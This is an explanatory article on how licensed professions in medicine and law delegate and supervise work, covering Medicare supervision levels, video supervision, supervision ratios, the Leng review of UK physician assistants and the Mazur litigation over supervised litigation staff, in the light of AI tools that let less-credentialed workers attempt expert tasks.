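# Supervision ratios and delegated authority when AI lets less-credentialed workers do expert tasks

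## How licensed professions delegate and supervise work

Licensing laws in medicine, law, pharmacy and many other fields reserve certain tasks for people who hold a particular licence. Most licence-holders delegate some of this work to less-credentialed workers. Physicians have physician assistants examine and treat patients, pharmacists leave much of the dispensing to technicians, and lawyers give drafting to paralegals. The professional who delegates the work usually remains responsible for it, so legislatures, professional boards and insurers set rules on how close the professional must be to the work and, in some cases, how many people one professional may supervise. They wrote most of these rules for workers whose skill came from training and experience. AI tools that propose a diagnosis or draft a contract let less-credentialed workers attempt tasks their training did not cover, while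 the supervisor remains responsible for the result.

Suppose a patient comes to a small clinic with a rash that has been spreading for a month. The clinic's nurse practitioner, a nurse with advanced clinical training, photographs the rash and runs the picture through an AI tool, which returns a list of likely conditions. She agrees with the top one, records it as the diagnosis and starts treatment. A few years ago she would have sent the patient to a doctor. The clinic's files list a doctor as her supervisor, but that doctor works in another town and will not hear about the visit unless the nurse practitioner calls.

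Who answers for that diagnosis depends on the state where the clinic is, even if the patient, nurse, rash and software are the same. In some American states a nurse practitioner may examine, diagnose and prescribe under her own licence, without a supervising physician. This is called independent practice, and she is responsible for the diagnosis. Other states require a physician to supervise her, which makes the same act delegation, meaning handing a task to another person while keeping responsibility for it. According to *Legal requirements for supervising non-physician clinicians*, a guide from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), the supervising physician then keeps ultimate responsibility for the care, and the nurse may perform only those medical acts that the physician has specifically authorised. Her delegated authority is the set of decisions she may make without asking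 first. In a supervision state, it covers this diagnosis only if the physician has authorised her to diagnose skin conditions.

Whether a worker needs supervision depends on the profession as well as the place. In Massachusetts, according to AAFP's listing, nurse practitioners may practise independently, while physician assistants, who often do similar work, need a supervising physician. Alabama requires supervision for physician assistants and a collaborative agreement for nurse practitioners, which is a contract setting out how the nurse and physician will work together. Some states grant independence after a set number of hours. One requires 3,000 hours of practice under a physician and another requires 2,080 hours in a collaborative setting, so a nurse who reaches the threshold can move from delegated to independent practice without working any differently. The legal profession draws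 a similar distinction, and the central question in the English case of Mazur was whether staff with no right of their own to conduct litigation may do so under a solicitor's supervision.

### Medicare's three levels

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has three levels of supervision that specify how close a supervisor must be. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, defines them in section 410.32 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The section covers diagnostic tests, but other Medicare rules also use its definitions. The current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, under *Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests*.

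General supervision is the loosest level. The physician has overall direction and control of the procedure but need not be present while it happens. The physician also remains responsible for training the staff who perform it and maintaining the equipment. CMS applies this level to portable X-rays, so a technician can film a patient's hip at home with no physician in the building. In November 2026 CMS chose the same level for health and well-being coaching, which Medicare will pay for under its 2027 fee schedule. General supervision also covers some services that can carry risk. Bradley's *CMS Lowers Physician Supervision Requirement for Outpatient Therapeutic Services* (2019), a law firm's briefing, reports that CMS has moved blood transfusion and the drawing of arterial blood, as well as nail trimming, from direct to general supervision in hospital outpatient departments.

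Traditional direct supervision requires the physician to be in the same office suite, though not in the same room, and immediately available to step in throughout the service. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) makes this the default for work that staff do in a doctor's office as part of the doctor's course of treatment, but allows general supervision for designated care management and behavioural health services. For example, a nurse can give a patient allergy treatment in one room while the allergist sees someone else down the corridor. CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) proposes direct supervision for clinical staff who talk with patients about their wishes for future care.

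Personal supervision means a physician is in the room, and for a diagnostic test the physician must stay from beginning to end. Medicare's separate rule for teaching physicians is slightly less strict. The consulting firm PYA explains in *Navigating Permanent Changes to Direct Supervision and Teaching Physician Requirements* that when a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, treats a patient face to face, the teaching physician must be physically present for the key part of the service, with an exception for rural areas.

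Section 410.32 lets nurse practitioners, physician assistants and certain other clinicians, as well as physicians, supervise diagnostic tests at any of these levels, to the extent their state allows. The same clinician can be supervised on one task and supervise another.

Medicare's supervision levels are conditions of payment, not rules about who may practise medicine. If a clinic performs a test without the required supervision, Medicare classes the test as not reasonable and necessary and refuses the claim, even if the clinic has satisfied its state board. State law and state boards determine who may perform the test, and CMS leaves that decision to them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), staff whose work a doctor bills for must also meet any licensing requirements their state imposes. A clinic can therefore have a doctor down the corridor, as Medicare requires, while a nurse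 does something her state forbids.

Medicare's payment rules also give clinics a financial reason to involve physicians. Medicare normally pays a nurse practitioner or physician assistant 85% of the physician's rate, but it pays 100% when the service is "incident to" a physician's care. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Virtual Direct Supervision Allowed for ‘Incident to’ Medicare Billing*, the physician must first have seen the patient for that problem, and the nurse must work under direct supervision. For a service that pays a physician $100, the supervisor's involvement earns the clinic an extra $15. The nurse with the rash patient would not qualify for the full rate, because no doctor has seen the rash. She could qualify if the doctor had diagnosed it last month and left her the follow-up. These rules also apply in independent-practice states, so a nurse whose license lets her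 practice without supervision may still need it for the clinic to bill at the full rate.

### Direct supervision by live video

Before the pandemic, a doctor available only by video did not meet the requirement for direct supervision. On 31 March 2020, CMS began letting supervisors meet it through live two-way audio and video, and it kept renewing this temporary measure until the end of 2025. In the 2025 fee schedule, CMS still declined to make the change permanent for every service, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Extends Remote Supervision Flexibilities in CY 2025 Rule*. Since 1 January 2026, the definition of direct supervision has permanently included virtual supervision for most services, meaning that the supervisor can be immediately available by live audio and video instead of physically present.

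The permanent rule covers incident-to services, diagnostic tests, and cardiac and pulmonary rehabilitation, according to CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* (2025). It does not change personal supervision, which still requires the physician to be in the room. Audio-only contact, such as a telephone call, does not count as direct supervision, and secure messaging did not count under the temporary version either. CMS also excluded procedures with a global surgery indicator of 010 or 090, for which Medicare's single payment includes follow-up care for ten days after minor procedures or ninety days after major ones. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) says the reason is patient safety and the ability to intervene quickly on the spot.

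That second exclusion tracks risk only roughly, because CMS is using an indicator of how Medicare bundles its payments as a proxy for danger. Many services with neither code can also go wrong quickly. For example, a patient may react badly to the contrast dye for a scan, and Reed Smith warns that state law and professional standards may restrict virtual supervision of such scans even though Medicare does not.

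Doctors' organisations mostly liked the change. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS finalizes increased pay rates for physicians in 2026* reported that the American Medical Association had lobbied for it and said it was pleased. Some objectors argued that virtual supervision would obscure who had done the work, since a nurse's service is billed under a physician's name. CMS accepted the concern but concluded that "the benefits of increased flexibility and access outweigh potential attribution issues". It also told supervisors to judge case by case whether video was suitable, although their income depends on the decision.

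Lawyers and compliance specialists describe the supervisor's duty slightly differently. Venable's *Permanent Changes to the CMS Definition of Physician Direct Supervision* (2026), another law firm's note, states that the supervisor must be able to see and hear the service in real time. Mulaik's *Supervision Requirements in 2026* (2026), written for managers of medical imaging departments, says the physician need not watch continuously, so long as he or she can join at once. The two are compatible if "able to see" means having a working link rather than watching it. Section 410.32 fits Mulaik's reading better, since it mentions presence and availability but no duty to observe. On that reading, the doctor in the other town could see her own patients, with the link ready, and still be directly supervising the nurse.

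Some tests require personal supervision when an ordinary technologist performs them. Under an exception that predates video supervision, CMS lets a registered radiologist assistant, a technologist with a further certification, perform them under direct supervision where state law allows. Direct supervision can now take place over video, so, as Mulaik points out, a test that once needed a physician in the room can go ahead with the physician on a screen.

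The old requirement that a supervising doctor be in the office suite limited how many people the doctor could supervise, though nobody designed it for that purpose. The doctor could be immediately available only to people in that suite, which had a limited number of rooms. Video supervision removes that limit, and section 410.32 does not set a numerical one to replace it. A doctor could in principle be on call to six clinics at once, but would not be immediately available to both if two needed help at the same time.

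### Three ways to count a ratio

A supervision ratio is the number of supervisees, or of simultaneous cases, per supervisor. The hard part of writing one into law is deciding what to count.

Suppose the state has a supervision limit of six, and the distant doctor supervises for a group of clinics and has signed agreements with twelve nurse practitioners, most of them part-time. At ten o'clock on a Tuesday, five are at work. Two have one patient each, and the other three have two each, one in the consulting room and one next door waiting for a result, which makes eight open cases.

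| What the limit counts | Figure on Tuesday at ten | Within a limit of six? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisees on the books | 12 | No |
| Supervisees working at the same moment | 5 | Yes |
| Cases open at the same moment | 8 | No |

The doctor's morning is the same in every row of the table, but whether it is lawful depends on which noun the statute uses, a detail most readers would overlook.

A supervision ratio can count the people on the books, the people at work, or the open cases. An inspector can check the number on the books from an office, and it reflects the work of drawing up agreements, learning what each person is good at, and meeting them. But it treats a nurse who works one day a week like one who works five. The number at work is closer to the number who might call the supervisor for help, though an employer can lower it by spreading the same staff over longer hours. The number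 of open cases comes closest to measuring the risk that two patients will be in trouble at once with only one doctor to help. Medicare's anaesthesia rule uses this count, with a limit of four concurrent cases. However, cases open and close all day, and someone has to keep the record.

The number of supervisors can also be misleading. AAFP's guidelines allow a designated alternate of the same specialty to stand in for the supervising physician. If the group signs up a second doctor who never works the same shifts as the first, it can report twelve nurses to two supervisors, or six to one. It would then meet the limit it had exceeded under the same counting method, even though there is still only one doctor on duty at a time.

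None of these figures measures completed work. If the AI tool lets each of the five nurses complete four visits an hour instead of three, the doctor becomes answerable for twenty diagnoses an hour instead of fifteen, but the numbers in the table stay the same.

### What a supervisor can do before, during and after the work

Even a well-chosen ratio only sets how many workers share a supervisor's time, not how the supervisor spends it. A supervisor can affect a piece of delegated work at only three points.

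A supervisor can set limits and give approval before the work begins. Under AAFP's guidelines, the physician should make sure that every delegated activity falls within the clinician's education, training and experience. The guidelines also advise physicians to supervise only within their own field, so a geriatrician should not supervise someone who mainly treats children. Under Medicare's general supervision, training and equipment also belong to this stage. The AAFP test is hard to apply when the clinician relies on AI. The nurse could name the rash only with the software, which is not part of her education, training or experience. Read literally, the guideline would bar her from doing so. A supervisor who reads it loosely has to decide how far the tool's abilities count as hers.

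During the work, the supervisor can be available. AAFP asks that the physician or an alternate be reachable, in person or electronically, whenever the clinician is caring for patients. Medicare's direct and personal supervision both apply almost entirely at this stage, though under personal supervision the doctor is in the room and can see a mistake without being told. A doctor who is not in the room relies on escalation, which means the supervisee must refer the case up. This works when a nurse knows she is unsure. If the AI tool's top suggestion is wrong but looks right, and she has no doubts, she won't call the doctor, so the doctor's availability doesn't help the patient.

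Supervisors can also review work after it is done. AAFP expects physicians to keep reviewing the clinician's work and records. Some states set a schedule for contact between physician assistants and their supervisors, with one requiring weekly meetings and another monthly contact. Medicare goes further for hospital outpatient treatment under a physician's order. Bradley notes that it requires the physician to see the patient in person often enough to judge progress and change the treatment if necessary. Few supervisors can reread everything, so the usual method is sample review, which means checking a selected share of finished work, including cases that nobody escalated.

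Reviewing a random sample of charts protects individual patients poorly but is fairly good at detecting repeated errors. Suppose the doctor reads one chart in ten, chosen at random, and always recognises an error on reading it. The chance of catching the wrong diagnosis of the patient with the rash is then 10%, and the review happens after treatment has started. If the tool leads the nurse into the same error with ten patients, the chance that the doctor reads at least one of their charts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With twenty patients, it is about 88%.

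By contrast, a limit set in advance applies however sure the nurse is. If the doctor had told the nurse to refer any rash that had lasted more than three weeks, this patient would have reached a doctor. So would every patient with persistent but ordinary eczema, and the clinic would lose much of the benefit it bought the tool for.

A supervisor who neglects all three stages can still satisfy a fair number of rules. The doctor in the other town may have a signed agreement and a working video link, and may count as one supervisor in a lawful ratio, yet never have set a limit, taken a call or opened a chart. This is nominal supervision, which exists on paper but gives the supervisor no real knowledge or control of the work. The doctor is still answerable for how the rash is handled.

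### Four views of what the rules should become

Some people want the law to cap the number of people or cases per supervisor. They argue that a supervisor's attention is limited and that employers will stretch any standard that does not include a number. Others would set no single limit for everyone, and would instead require closer supervision when the task is more dangerous or the worker less experienced. Advocates of wider delegation believe that as AI improves, less-credentialed workers should make more decisions without asking, and should need no supervisor for some tasks. A fourth group wants oversight of the AI tool itself, with testing before clinics adopt it and monitoring afterwards, because a software fault affects every worker who relies on it.

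## The case for fixed limits on how many people one professional supervises

A supervisor can deal with only one emergency at a time. Suppose each patient in an assistant's care needs the supervising doctor 5% of the time, at unpredictable moments. With two patients, both will need the doctor at once 0.25% of the time. At least two will need the doctor at once 1.4% of the time with four patients, and 5.7% of the time with eight. (For n patients who each need the doctor a share p of the time, the figure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.) Doubling the number of patients from four to eight roughly quadruples the clashes because the number of pairs who could need the doctor at once rises from six to 28. This calculation assumes that emergencies are independent, so it understates the risk when they cluster, as they may if every operation in a hospital starts at eight o'clock and the risky opening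 minutes coincide.

Employers have a financial reason to put up with those clashes. A hospital with 24 operating theatres needs twelve supervising anaesthetists if each covers two theatres, six if each covers four, and three if each covers eight. The hospital saves on salaries, while the supervisors stay answerable for whatever goes wrong. AI could strengthen this incentive, because if a tool lets each assistant get through more work, adding another assistant under the same doctor brings in more money than it used to.

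Doctors' organisations usually begin with differences in training. Smith's *Medical training and scope of practice*, from the American Medical Association's (AMA's) news service, reports that a new nurse practitioner may have as few as 500 hours of patient care, a physician assistant 2,000 and a physician 12,000 to 16,000. The AMA concludes that a physician should lead the team. This supports having a supervisor, but it doesn't establish whether one supervisor can manage four people or eight. The case for a cap also needs the premise that a leader with too many people to watch can't supervise them properly.

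Fixed limits are also easier to enforce than a requirement that supervision be adequate. The Doctors' Association UK (DAUK, 2026) objects to government plans to make a physician assistant's permitted work depend on the supervisor's confidence in that assistant, and wants boundaries that are "clear, national and enforceable". DAUK is mainly discussing which patients assistants may see, but the same reasoning applies to ratios. An inspector can check a ratio by counting assistants, but needs expert opinion to show that supervision was inadequate, and usually nobody asks for that opinion until a patient has been harmed.

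### Medicare's limit of four anaesthetics

In many American operating theatres a nurse anaesthetist or an anaesthesiologist assistant gives the anaesthetic while an anaesthesiologist, who is a physician, oversees several rooms. Medicare calls this arrangement medical direction. Under the federal regulation, which FindLaw's *Conditions for payment* reproduces, Medicare pays for it only if the anaesthesiologist directs no more than four cases at once and does seven things for each patient:

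1. examines and evaluates the patient beforehand;
2. prescribes the anaesthesia plan;
3. takes part personally in its most demanding stages, including, where they apply, induction (putting the patient under) and emergence (bringing the patient round);
4. makes sure that a qualified person carries out any part of the plan that the anaesthesiologist does not;
5. monitors the anaesthetic at frequent intervals;
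6. stays physically present and available for emergencies;
7. provides the care the patient needs afterwards.

The duties can constrain the anaesthesiologist before the numerical limit does. If four operations are due to start at eight and each induction takes ten minutes, the anaesthesiologist can't attend all four, so the hospital has to stagger the starts at 8.00, 8.10, 8.20 and 8.30. The same conflict arises when two patients wake at the same time. A ratio of one to four alone would let the anaesthesiologist spend the morning in an office. Because this rule also requires attendance, it guards against nominal supervision better than most of the caps that legislatures have written.

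While directing, the anaesthesiologist also may not perform other services that would mean neglecting any of the seven duties. The exception, according to a billing policy from CHLA, a children's hospital in Los Angeles, is that the anaesthesiologist may deal with a short emergency in the immediate area. Only the anaesthesiologist may record in the notes that all the conditions were met, so Medicare relies on a statement from the person whose fee depends on it. Still, an auditor can compare four patients' notes to see whether one doctor claims to have been in two rooms at once.

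Medicare allows a fifth concurrent case but pays less. Each operation has a fixed number of base units, which reflect its difficulty, and every 15 minutes adds a time unit. A two-hour operation with five base units therefore earns 13 units for an anaesthesiologist working alone. According to manual text on the website of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), the fee for directing two, three or four cases is half the solo rate for each. Directing two such operations at once therefore earns 13 units, three earns 19.5 and four earns 26.

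When an anaesthesiologist takes on a fifth concurrent case, Medicare classes the work as medical supervision instead of medical direction. Medical direction is the closer involvement, according to Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, a guide from one of Medicare's payment contractors. AAPC's *Remember AD for maxed concurrent cases*, a note for medical billing staff, explains that the contractor may allow only three base units per procedure under medical supervision, and possibly one additional time unit if the physician can document being present at induction. The lower rate applies to all five cases. Five of the two-hour operations would earn between 15 and 20 units, compared with 26 for four. The anaesthesiologist would need seven rooms, and proof of attending every induction, to earn more than with four.

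The penalty depends on the length of the operation, though. A short procedure worth six units in total earns three under medical direction, which is no more than Medicare pays for it above the limit. On a day of such procedures, supervising a fifth room adds a fee without reducing the payment for the other four. Medicare's cap is therefore strict for long operations but does little to limit supervision of short ones, where patients are anesthetized and woken most often.

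### Britain's limit of two, and the Leng Review

Physician assistants in anaesthesia, until recently called anaesthesia associates, train for two years after a first degree or an earlier healthcare career. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Physician Assistant in Anaesthesia Scope of Practice 2025* (2025) allows one supervisor to be responsible for at most two anaesthetised patients at once. Both patients must be in the same theatre suite, and the supervisor must be able to reach either within two minutes. The supervisor must attend every induction and may not take on a solo case or any other duty that they could not drop immediately.

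RCoA also requires departments to plan in advance to send another supervisor to the second patient if the first patient's emergency occupies the original one. Unplanned surgery and work outside the theatre suite, such as in an emergency department, need one supervisor for each assistant. The British limit relies on a good deal of judgement about risk, and an experienced supervisor helps to choose the patients for paired lists, who should be healthy or have only mild disease.

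The RCoA wrote most of this in 2024, during a national row about associates. Hospitals and general practices had been hiring physician associates, the British counterpart of physician assistants, and several patients had died after seeing one. The government asked Professor Gillian Leng to find out whether physician associates and anaesthesia associates were safe and effective. *The Leng review* (Leng, 2025) counted more than 3,500 full-time-equivalent physician associates in England, but only 120 anaesthesia associates. It found little research, most of it poor, and no compelling evidence that physician associates in general practice were either safe or unsafe. *Physician associates and anaesthetic associates in UK* (Greenhalgh and McKee, 2025) found no studies of safety incidents.

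Leng kept both roles and made 18 recommendations. She wanted "associate" changed to "assistant", and each physician assistant to have a named doctor as line manager with overall responsibility for them. Supervising doctors should get training and extra time for supervision. Physician assistants should not see undifferentiated patients (those with new symptoms whom no clinician has yet assessed), except within clearly defined national protocols. For anaesthesia, Leng told the service to keep to RCoA's 2024 boundaries, including the limit of two.

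Leng recommended no number for physician assistants in general, although the government had asked the review to consider "optimal" staff ratios, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. None of the 18 recommendations stops a hospital from naming one doctor as line manager for twenty assistants. The extra time she wants supervisors to have would make that harder, if employers grant it.

The government accepted all of Leng's recommendations on the day they were published, but implementation has been slow. NHS England (2025) told employers not to let physician assistants see patients with undiagnosed problems. SSLMCs, a body representing family doctors in Surrey and Sussex, pointed out at the time that the national protocols in Leng's exception did not exist. Pulse found that a new NHS contract document still described physician assistants as a possible first point of contact for patients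 with undiagnosed problems.

The associates' union, United Medical Associate Professionals, went to court to stop the changes. The British Medical Association (BMA, 2026) reported in July that a High Court judge had refused permission for the case and found every ground unarguable. The union tried again at an oral hearing in September, and *High Court considers challenge to implementation of Leng Review* (Fitness to Practise News, 2026) reported that Mr Justice Sheldon had reserved judgment.

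In October 2026, the government's draft protocol for undifferentiated patients finally proposed a limit for physician assistants, allowing one day-to-day supervisor to oversee up to three. Pye (2026) explains in *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients* that in hospitals, the assistant would have to work in a consultant-led team, and a doctor would make the final diagnosis. In general practice, the supervising GP would review the list of patients with minor ailments and stay on site.

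Doctors' organisations are not satisfied with the limit of three. The BMA says physician assistants should not assess these patients at all, and the Royal College of Radiologists takes the same position for its own specialty in draft guidance (Waters, 2026, *PAs' work in radiology defined in draft guidance by college*). DAUK objects that the draft would let doctors about four years into specialist training act as supervisors while they are still under supervision themselves, which the RCoA bans in anaesthesia. This objection bears more directly on ratios, because a hospital could meet the limit of three by using these trainees as supervisors.

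The limit would also have little force, because the Department of Health and Social Care has said that the final protocol will be advisory and will create no directly enforceable legal duties. A manager who gave a supervisor four assistants would not be breaking the law. On 4 December 2026 the consultation was still open. The department had approached 84 organisations and was refusing to name them, according to *PA consultation 'lacks transparency' as stakeholders remain unpublished, says BMA* (Pye, 2026).

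### Caps in force

American states have written caps into law for other jobs. California raised its limit for physician assistants from four to eight in January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 3516*, 2026). Minnesota caps the number of pharmacy technicians, and the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4966* (2026), a bill to abolish that cap, includes the current law. Arkansas has a rule that covers other pharmacy staff as well as technicians, according to a summary by NACDS, the trade association for chain pharmacies.

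| Workers | Limit per supervisor | What the limit counts | What backs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia staff, US Medicare | 4 | Cases open at the same moment | Lower payment |
| Physician assistants in anaesthesia, UK | 2 | Anaesthetised patients at the same moment | Royal college guidance |
| Physician assistants, California | 8 | Assistants supervised "at any one time" | State law |
| Pharmacy technicians, Minnesota (April 2026) | 3, plus 1 per pharmacy if a technician there is certified | Technicians | State law |
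| Pharmacy support staff, Arkansas | 4 | Technicians and similar staff, but not clerks, delivery staff, graduate interns or interns on accredited placements | Pharmacy board rule |

California's wording is most naturally read as limiting how many people work under a doctor at one time, which would let the doctor supervise more than eight in total. None of these caps limits the amount of work completed, unlike the American daily limit on how many slides laboratory staff can screen for cancer.

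### Objections to caps, and a reply

The differences between the limits in the table are hard to explain by the limits of human attention. An anaesthetist in New York may supervise twice as many people as one in London. Differences in training and in the choice of patients may explain part of that gap. California also doubled its cap on how many physician assistants a doctor may supervise, which neither those differences nor a change in doctors' attention can easily explain. Researchers have studied anaesthesiologists' staffing in the United States, but the British studies that Leng reviewed did little to adjust for differences in supervision. Legislators and colleges mostly settled on these figures by negotiation.

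A single limit also applies equally to easy and hard work. Eight physician assistants taking medical histories in people's homes may need less of a doctor's time than two in an emergency department. California made this distinction in 2023, when it let a physician supervise eight assistants instead of four if they did only home health evaluations, without treating or prescribing. A cap low enough for the emergency department wastes doctors' time elsewhere, but raising it to suit home visits would make it ineffective in the emergency department.

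Caps can protect incomes too. A limit of two assistants per anaesthetist guarantees work for one anaesthetist for every two theatres, however capable the assistants are. It also determines whether assistants are worth employing. Leng cites a study which calculated that the two-to-one model would cost no more than a doctor only if each anaesthesia associate earned less than £40,000 a year, and they earn more than that on NHS pay scales. The study ignored any time the supervisor gained, as well as work before and after the operation. Leng heard from many anaesthetists who thought the role might be redundant, now that so many young doctors want to train in anaesthesia. The BMA is a trade union, and DAUK wants to protect doctors' training places as well as patients.

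This is a good reason to ask for evidence beyond the profession's word, but it isn't a reason to trust the other side more. Signify Health, which sponsored California's 2023 exception, sells home health evaluations. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2023) records that the board opposed the bill, which passed anyway.

The objection that fixed limits could keep people from work they are competent to do is stronger against limits on tasks than against ratios. In 2025 the High Court upheld the decision of the General Medical Council, which regulates associates, not to set hard limits on what they may do. According to Healthcare Management's *High Court dismisses judicial review over regulation of PAs*, this concern was part of the reasoning. A ratio doesn't restrict tasks, so a very able assistant can do everything she did before. The employer has to find another supervisor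 once the current ones have as many people as the ratio allows.

Defenders of caps can concede that the numbers are crude and still point to what happened without them. Their best evidence is Leng's account of physician associates. When hospitals ran short of doctors, some used associates to fill gaps in medical rotas, expecting doctors to supervise them. Those doctors don't appear to have been given training in supervision or time to do it. Everyone agreed that supervision should be adequate, but this didn't stop hospitals from using associates this way. In anaesthesia, where a consultant often worked with two associates, Leng found more measured expansion and better-defined ways of working. The comparison is only suggestive, because there were so few anaesthesia associates and they did narrower work.

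Guidance alone also failed to limit what some anaesthesia departments did. The Royal College of Anaesthetists acknowledges that a number of them let anaesthesia associates take on roles beyond its 2016 guidance, which is partly why it wrote the new version. A cap's advantage over judgement comes from a penalty that someone will actually impose, such as Medicare's lower fee or a state board's power over a licence.

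A cap backed by a penalty helps supervisors as well as inspectors. If a salaried doctor thinks a fifth assistant is too many, an enforceable cap of four lets her refuse without discussing her own competence. Without it, she would have to tell her manager that she can't cope, and the manager could reply that a colleague copes with six. She would still have to argue her case under California's cap of eight, because she would be four assistants below the limit.

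## The case for matching supervision to risk without a fixed number

The time a supervisor needs to spend on each worker depends on the work. Suppose two English solicitors each have 20 hours a week for supervision. One oversees experienced paralegals who send standard letters about minor car accidents, and each paralegal needs about an hour a week. The other oversees trainees preparing appeals against deportation. He has to read every file, which takes five hours a week for each trainee. She can supervise 20 people, but he can supervise only four. A cap of eight would leave 12 of her supervision hours unused and let him take on twice as many trainees as he has time for. If he also has clients of his own and can spare only ten hours, his limit falls to two.

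A legislature could respond by writing several caps, as California did when it set a separate one for home health evaluations. But covering every combination of three levels of danger, three of experience and three of spare time would take 27 caps. Each could also go out of date whenever a new AI tool made a task easier or let workers finish more of it. Supporters of risk-based supervision would rather have the law require adequate supervision and let employers and supervisors decide what that means for each task, worker and supervisor.

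The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, matches supervision to risk and sets no general limit on how many people a solicitor may supervise. In 2025, a High Court ruling in a dispute over an unpaid legal bill put this approach in doubt by finding that no amount of supervision was enough for one kind of work.

### The Mazur litigation

The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys claimed £54,263.50 in fees from two clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, and hired Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors to recover the money. Goldsmith Bowers signed the claim form in its own name. Its employee Peter Middleton signed the particulars of claim, which set out the details of the case. He was "Head of Commercial Litigation", according to Local Government Lawyer, but had no practising certificate, the licence that solicitors need for this work. Mazur and Stuart asked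 the court to have a qualified solicitor replace him.

Deputy District Judge Campbell paused the case, having seen no sign that anyone else at Goldsmith Bowers was involved in it. The firm put a solicitor in charge and reported itself to the SRA. The SRA replied that the firm's employees were entitled to do reserved legal work, and declined to investigate. A county court judge relied on that letter when he restarted the case and ordered Mazur and Stuart to pay £10,653 in costs. They appealed.

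In September 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon ruled in the High Court that employees may not conduct litigation unless they are authorised themselves, even under a solicitor's supervision. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities for authorised people. Parliament made an express exception for supervised staff in some of them, such as probate work, but not in litigation, so the judge concluded that no exception existed there. *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2026), from 39 Essex Chambers, explains that staff could still support a solicitor in conducting litigation. The judge quashed a costs order in the case without deciding whether the employee, Middleton, had supported the litigation or conducted it.

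The ruling in effect set the number of people a solicitor could supervise in carrying out the formal steps of a lawsuit at zero. It also made mistakes more serious, since conducting litigation without authorisation is a crime, and a client whose firm had done so might not recover legal costs from the losing side. Judges began to question who had signed court documents, and 39 Essex Chambers describes one hearing that the court adjourned until the signatory had supplied a statement about their experience. The Law Centres Network, whose members give free legal advice, warned that some centres might not survive.

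The ruling also affected many legal executives, lawyers who qualify by a different route from solicitors. Some had run cases for years without their own right to conduct litigation. Their professional body, CILEX, had taken no part in the case and first heard of the judgment when the court published it, but it obtained permission to appeal. *Mazur & others v CILEX & others* (Miller and Nelson, 2026), written by CILEX's lawyers, quotes the appeal judgment at length.

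In *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026), the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court on 31 March. Sir Colin Birss, who gave the main judgment, held that the "conduct of litigation" in the Act refers to tasks, such as issuing a claim. To "carry on" the conduct of litigation is to direct and control those tasks and take responsibility for them, which only an authorised person may do. If a paralegal issues a claim on behalf of a solicitor who keeps responsibility for it, the solicitor carries on the conduct of litigation and the paralegal commits no offence. In support of this reading, the court cited solicitors' long history of delegating work to unqualified clerks, which Parliament had shown no sign of wanting to end.

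The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, first argued that an authorised person must personally take every step that counts as conducting litigation. It later withdrew this argument and joined the SRA in accepting that staff could take some steps without prior approval if they followed strict protocols. CILEX's lawyers used this concession against both bodies. They argued that if a paralegal may lawfully start a case that no solicitor has looked at, it must be because the solicitor is responsible for the step without having approved it.

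The court therefore refused to require prior approval for all delegated work. Some work needs close control, including approval in advance. For routine work, it may be enough for the solicitor to meet the worker regularly and check a sample of their work. The judges left the details to the regulators. On this reasoning, a paralegal might issue standard claims for unpaid phone bills and have a solicitor check a sample later, but should get the solicitor's approval before dropping a seriously injured client's case.

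Lady Justice Andrews agreed, but warned that a worker who is not "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual" commits an offence. In its April guidance, the Law Society interpreted this to mean that poor supervision could itself lead to prosecution. *MAZUR MATTERS 58*, a post on the litigators' blog Civil Litigation Brief, told readers to supervise staff properly or risk going to jail.

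The Law Society then asked the court to confirm its interpretation. On 22 April the judges did the opposite and amended the judgment to remove the ambiguity. According to Legal Futures' *SRA set to issue Mazur guidance*, the Law Society's guidance now says that the adequacy of an existing system of delegation and supervision is "a regulatory matter for the authorised person and the firm". In *After Mazur, is bad supervision really a criminal offence?*, Miller argues that this leaves the criminal offence for the rare cases in which the solicitor's involvement is a sham. He acted for the winning side, but the amended guidance supports his argument.

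The criminal law reaches only the most extreme kind of nominal supervision. A solicitor whose name is on a case she has never heard of may be part of a sham, but one who looks at the case every few months is probably running a real system badly, which is for the SRA to deal with. This distinction will last for now, since CILEX's chief executive, Coupland (2026), reports that nobody is appealing *Mazur* further. By 18 May, 1,094 legal executives had already stopped relying on supervision by obtaining the right to conduct litigation independently.

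### What the SRA expects of supervisors

The SRA had argued in court for tighter limits and now had to write guidance for a more permissive rule. It published the guidance on 12 June and said its position remained that firms should take a "risk-based approach tailored to their circumstances" (SRA, 2026). The document grew from nine pages to 24, as Legal Futures noted in *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. The guidance adds no new legal requirements, but the SRA will consider it when deciding whether a firm has broken the existing ones.

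The SRA's *Effective supervision* begins with the factors that should determine how closely a firm supervises:

- how badly a mistake could hurt the client, for instance through prison or deportation, and whether the client is vulnerable;
- how much judgement the work takes;
- the worker's experience, competence and workload;
- the supervisor's capacity, including any clients of their own;
- whether the two work in the same place;
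- what other help the worker has, such as colleagues, tools or standard processes.

Legal restrictions on who may do the work come on top of these.

The SRA calls the number of people under one supervisor the span of supervision. It tells firms to consider how many people each supervisor can handle, given these factors, but gives no figure, even as a starting point. It warns that if the span is too wide, supervision may become infrequent or reactive, or rely too heavily on formal processes.

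It is more specific about how much work to check. When the work is dangerous or complex, the supervisor may need some awareness of every file. When the work is standardised and mostly low-risk, a small sample may be enough, but it should include work that the worker did not ask the supervisor to look at. This can catch mistakes that the worker did not escalate because they were confident the work was right.

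When a supervisor should review work also depends on its complexity. For simple advice, the supervisor may need to see only the final version. In a complex case, the supervisor should follow the work as it progresses, because a perfect final document is little use if the paralegal missed a deadline months earlier.

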